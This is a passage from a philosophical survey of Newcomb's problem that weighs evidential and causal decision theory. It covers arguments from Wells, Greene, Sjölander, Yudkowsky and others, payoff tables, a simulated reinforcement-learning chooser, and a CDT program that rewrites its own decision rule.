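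Wells agrees that the original argument fails and explains why with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each person the day before she chooses and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer even though she wastes $1,000 a month and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, he rewards people who have some neural property, and people with that property tend to take one box. People who take one box are richer because he gives them better opportunities.

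A one-boxer can answer that eye colour has nothing to do with how a person chooses. If Green took one box, she would still find that box empty, whereas anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, for whatever reason, will probably find it full. Wells's comparison shows that wealth isn't always a sign of rationality, but it doesn't show that a predicted choice is like an eye colour.

Wells thinks that results count when everyone has the same opportunities, but he rejects Arntzenius's baseball argument. Among people who have heard the same report, good or bad, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Followers of EDT would pay a small fee to silence the oracle if they could, but so would followers of CDT who understood how they would react to bad news, and neither group would end up richer.

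He offers a case of his own instead. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A woman must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay. He turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He leaves the light off if it contains the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide. She may look at the light, or she may spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. With a perfect predictor, the average results for people who look are:

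| | Light on | Light off | Everyone who looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT pays for the box whatever the light shows. She can foresee this, so she spends the $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that EDT is irrational.

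A defender of EDT can also use the table to reply. Among people who see the same light, those who pay for the box do better. They do worse overall only because the light is on for them a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters of the time for people who take the box for free. The same pattern appears in Ahmed's hospital example, and Wells compared people who had heard the same report when he defended EDT in the baseball case. His new argument therefore requires comparing people from the start of the problem.

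That comparison is fair to EDT in at least one respect, since a follower of EDT expects the loss and spends $2,000 to reduce it. She would do as well as a follower of CDT if she could bind herself at the start to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, so being unable to do so can't explain why followers of EDT do worse.

### Comparing acts or comparing theories

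Greene thinks the success of EDT's followers in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because it doesn't generalise. In transparent Newcomb, followers of both EDT and CDT take two boxes and tend to end up poor, while people who take only one tend to end up rich. He looks for a "success-first" theory, whose followers do well in both versions of the problem and elsewhere.

He proposes to test decision theories as a pharmacologist tests drugs, but with thought experiments:

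1. Describe everything the agent believes that bears on the choice.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and she has unlimited time to think.
3. Vary one thing, hold fixed whatever it doesn't influence, and work out the average results.

The verdict depends on what the experimenter varies and what he holds fixed:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes |
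|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything it does not cause, including the contents | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Everything it gives no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | Take one | Take one |

The first two rows match CDT and EDT. In the third row, the experiment has to start before the forecast, while adopting a theory can still influence what the predictor does. Greene prefers this experiment because he finds it odd to treat an agent's rationality as another obstacle to her goals, like ignorance or bad luck. The experiment favours smoking in the lesion case because no decision theory affects the lesion, so it doesn't recommend every choice that correlates with good outcomes.

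Greene excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. If a demon killed all followers of CDT, that would not count against the theory, just as poisoning every patient who received a drug would not count against the drug. But he denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality as such, because it responds to the choice it predicts, however the person reaches that choice.

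Even this test does not always favour taking one box. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever process produced the agent, not her rationality.

Greene finds no existing theory entirely satisfactory. McClennen's resolute chooser needs to have made a resolution beforehand, so she takes both boxes if she first hears of the forecast when offered the choice. Meacham's theory needs no resolution, but what its causal version recommends depends on the probability the initial self gives to the forecast still being to come. At the usual stakes, with a nearly perfect predictor, it recommends taking both boxes if that probability is below about 0.001. In his earlier dissertation, Greene proposed judging plans by their expected value "at the beginning", a rule he calls inceptive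 maximisation.

A causal theorist can accept all of Greene's results and reply that the woman at the boxes is choosing between acts, so the experiment in the first row is the relevant one.

### Enforcing one rule on everyone

Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who can use education or regulation to make a whole population follow one decision rule. He measures a rule by the average utility people would have if everyone followed it. In Newcomb's problem, the average for a rule d is

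$1,000 × P(take both under d) + $1,000,000 × P(predictor expects one box under d)

Suppose everyone takes one box when EDT is enforced and both when CDT is. Let Δ be the amount by which enforcing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both. CDT then does better if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

The predictor's past accuracy does not determine Δ. He may have been very accurate by using people's age, sex and education, because these influenced which rule people followed. Once the policy-maker imposes a rule on everyone, those facts no longer indicate what anyone will do, and the forecasts stay as they were. A predictor who reads eye movements or brain activity may notice the new rule. For example:

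| How he makes the forecast | Δ | EDT enforced | CDT enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| From background facts alone, expecting half the people to take one box | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| From signs of the rule itself, with 99% accuracy | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Part of the dispute is over which predictor to assume. Wells treats the forecast as something like the weather, unaffected by the rule people follow, which is true of the first predictor. Defenders of one-boxing usually have the second in mind.

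The EDT figure in the first row is questionable. Sjölander assumes that EDT followers rely on accurate statistics about the population before the policy-maker intervenes. If they knew that everyone now followed the same rule and that the predictor could not detect it, they would have little reason to treat their choice as evidence of his forecast. They would then probably take both boxes too, so CDT's $1,000 advantage may come from outdated statistics rather than from a difference between the rules.

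Sjölander also shows that a rule that randomises could beat both rules. If the predictor is slow to notice a small tendency to take both boxes but quick to notice a larger one, people can gain by occasionally taking both boxes.

### A simulated chooser

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which the predictor does respond to the rule. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they built an agent that compares policies by their worst expected result when it can't assign probabilities to the possibilities. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one.

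The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads this policy with an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect), and expects one box with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The average reward is therefore 11 − 10α + p × (20α − 11). It rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls with p if α is below 0.55, which gives these results:

| Accuracy | Always take one | Always take both | Best one-boxing rate |
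|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 | 0% |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 | Any |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 | 100% |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100% |

Aryal and colleagues averaged the agent's results over 1,000 episodes. They report that it consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward, so it switched from taking two boxes to taking one as the accuracy, α, passed 0.55. Sjölander's condition gives the same threshold. Switching from always taking one box to always taking both raises the probability of a two-box forecast by 2α − 1, which exceeds the ratio of the prizes, 0.1, when α exceeds 0.55.

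The simulation is weaker evidence for the agent's design than the title suggests. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities for its worst-case reasoning to handle. It succeeded because its model of the problem included the predictor's response to its policy. A CDT agent would have taken both boxes and earned $1 against a perfect predictor, but an EDT agent would have done as well as the simulated agent at every level of predictor accuracy.

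### What a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do

Another way to test a rule is to ask whether an agent that followed it would choose to keep it. Suppose a program that follows CDT can rewrite its own decision rule at 7 pm. Tomorrow it will face two Newcomb problems, set by different predictors who never err. One predictor copied its code at 6 pm today, and the other will copy it at 8 pm. Each will base his forecast only on his copy. The program reasons as follows:

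1. The 8 pm copy will contain any change made at 7 pm. A new rule that takes one box will therefore cause the later predictor to fill his box.
2. The 6 pm copy already exists, so no change can affect what the earlier predictor puts in his box. Whatever that is, a rule that takes both boxes will gain an extra $1,000.
3. The best new rule therefore takes one box if the forecast depends causally on the program's state after the change, and takes both otherwise.

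If c is the amount that the program expects to find in the earlier predictor's box, the values under CDT are:

| Rule adopted at 7 pm | Copied at 6 pm | Copied at 8 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both | c + $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always take one | c | $1,000,000 |
| Take one only if he copied the code after the change | c + $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The new rule is nicknamed "Son of CDT", after an entry in Arbital, an online reference work. It does badly against the predictor who copied the program at 6 pm. He can work out from his copy that the program will rewrite itself at 7 pm and then take both boxes, so he leaves the opaque one empty. A program that was going to adopt "always take one" would have received $1,000,000 from him. Under CDT, this doesn't count at 7 pm, because the program can no longer affect the 6 pm copy. Any agents the rewritten program later builds will also treat 7 pm as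 the dividing line.

The same division appears when a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that under CDT, anyone who can change the program after it is copied but before it acts should make it defect. They think that someone who writes the program before it is copied should not have it follow CDT. Self-modification therefore doesn't turn a follower of CDT into a follower of FDT or an updateless rule. Under either of those, the program would take one box from both predictors and cooperate with its copy no matter when it was copied.

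EDT also fails to recommend itself in some cases. In an example from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), people in a blind trial drink one of two sodas. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the drinker $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Each person then chooses an ice cream, and choosing vanilla pays $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. For a follower of EDT who has already drunk her soda, the expected value of choosing chocolate is therefore $900,000, and that of vanilla is $101,000. If she could bind herself before the sodas were randomly assigned, her choice would be no evidence of which one she would get, so vanilla would be worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She would therefore bind herself to choose vanilla, although she would choose chocolate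 if she waited. In Wells's case with the light, a follower of EDT would likewise arrange to follow CDT if she could.

### Whether replacing a rule refutes it

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, but Yudkowsky had earlier shown that this expectation needs a limit. In his example, a superintelligence that can read a woman's thoughts threatens to kill her daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her daughter would not meet this demand, because she would then be choosing by consequences. She should rewrite her decision rule if she can, but this doesn't make alphabetical order a better rule than maximising expected utility.

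Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent chooses, or would choose, and not on how she makes the choice. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor is equally reliable about everyone. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects someone to decide by tossing a coin.

A causal theorist can use a narrower standard for a fair test, on which outcomes may depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky grants that no rule does better than CDT on such problems, and that an agent who followed CDT and expected to face only such problems would not want to replace it. Newcomb's problem fails this standard because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. The two sides therefore disagree about which problems are a fair test, which is close to their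 original disagreement about whether a forecast should affect the choice.

Joyce gives the causal theorist's answer through two characters: Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene. Joyce takes her to be wishing for the options Irene had, which doesn't require thinking that Irene chose well. A causal theorist can add that the program that rewrote itself at 7 pm was following CDT when it did so, because rewriting itself was the act with the best effects.

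This defence of CDT may also be open to EDT. Wells lists ordinary reasons why someone might want her later self to abandon a good rule: she may expect to become irrational, lose information or change her values. He objects that followers of EDT would bind themselves even when none of these reasons applies. But a follower of CDT would do the same on the day before Newcomb's forecast, only because she will no longer be able to influence the predictor by the next day. If she thinks this excuses CDT, she needs to explain why a follower of EDT can't similarly appeal to the evidence she will have gained by the time she chooses.

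### Agreement about commitment

Carlsmith's suggestion that the dispute is partly verbal is plausible here. Before the forecast, followers of both rules would commit themselves to taking one box, and they would build a machine to do the same if they expected a predictor to examine it. One person may call taking one box rational, while another may call it an irrational act that it was rational to commit to. Once people have made a commitment they can't break, this difference in wording doesn't affect what they do.

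Someone who has made no commitment still has to act. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who always makes the choice she would have wanted the predictor to foresee. She does no better than a CDT agent who knew about the forecast in advance and could commit to a choice. But if neither learns of the forecast until the boxes are in front of them, Gloria takes one box and the CDT agent takes both.

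A person could try to remove this difference by resolving today to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. If the resolution bound her, CDT would count it as useful for any prediction not yet made. But it could not influence a predictor who studied her last week. When she faces that predictor's boxes, she may agree with everyone else about the value of commitment and still not know whether to leave the $1,000 behind.
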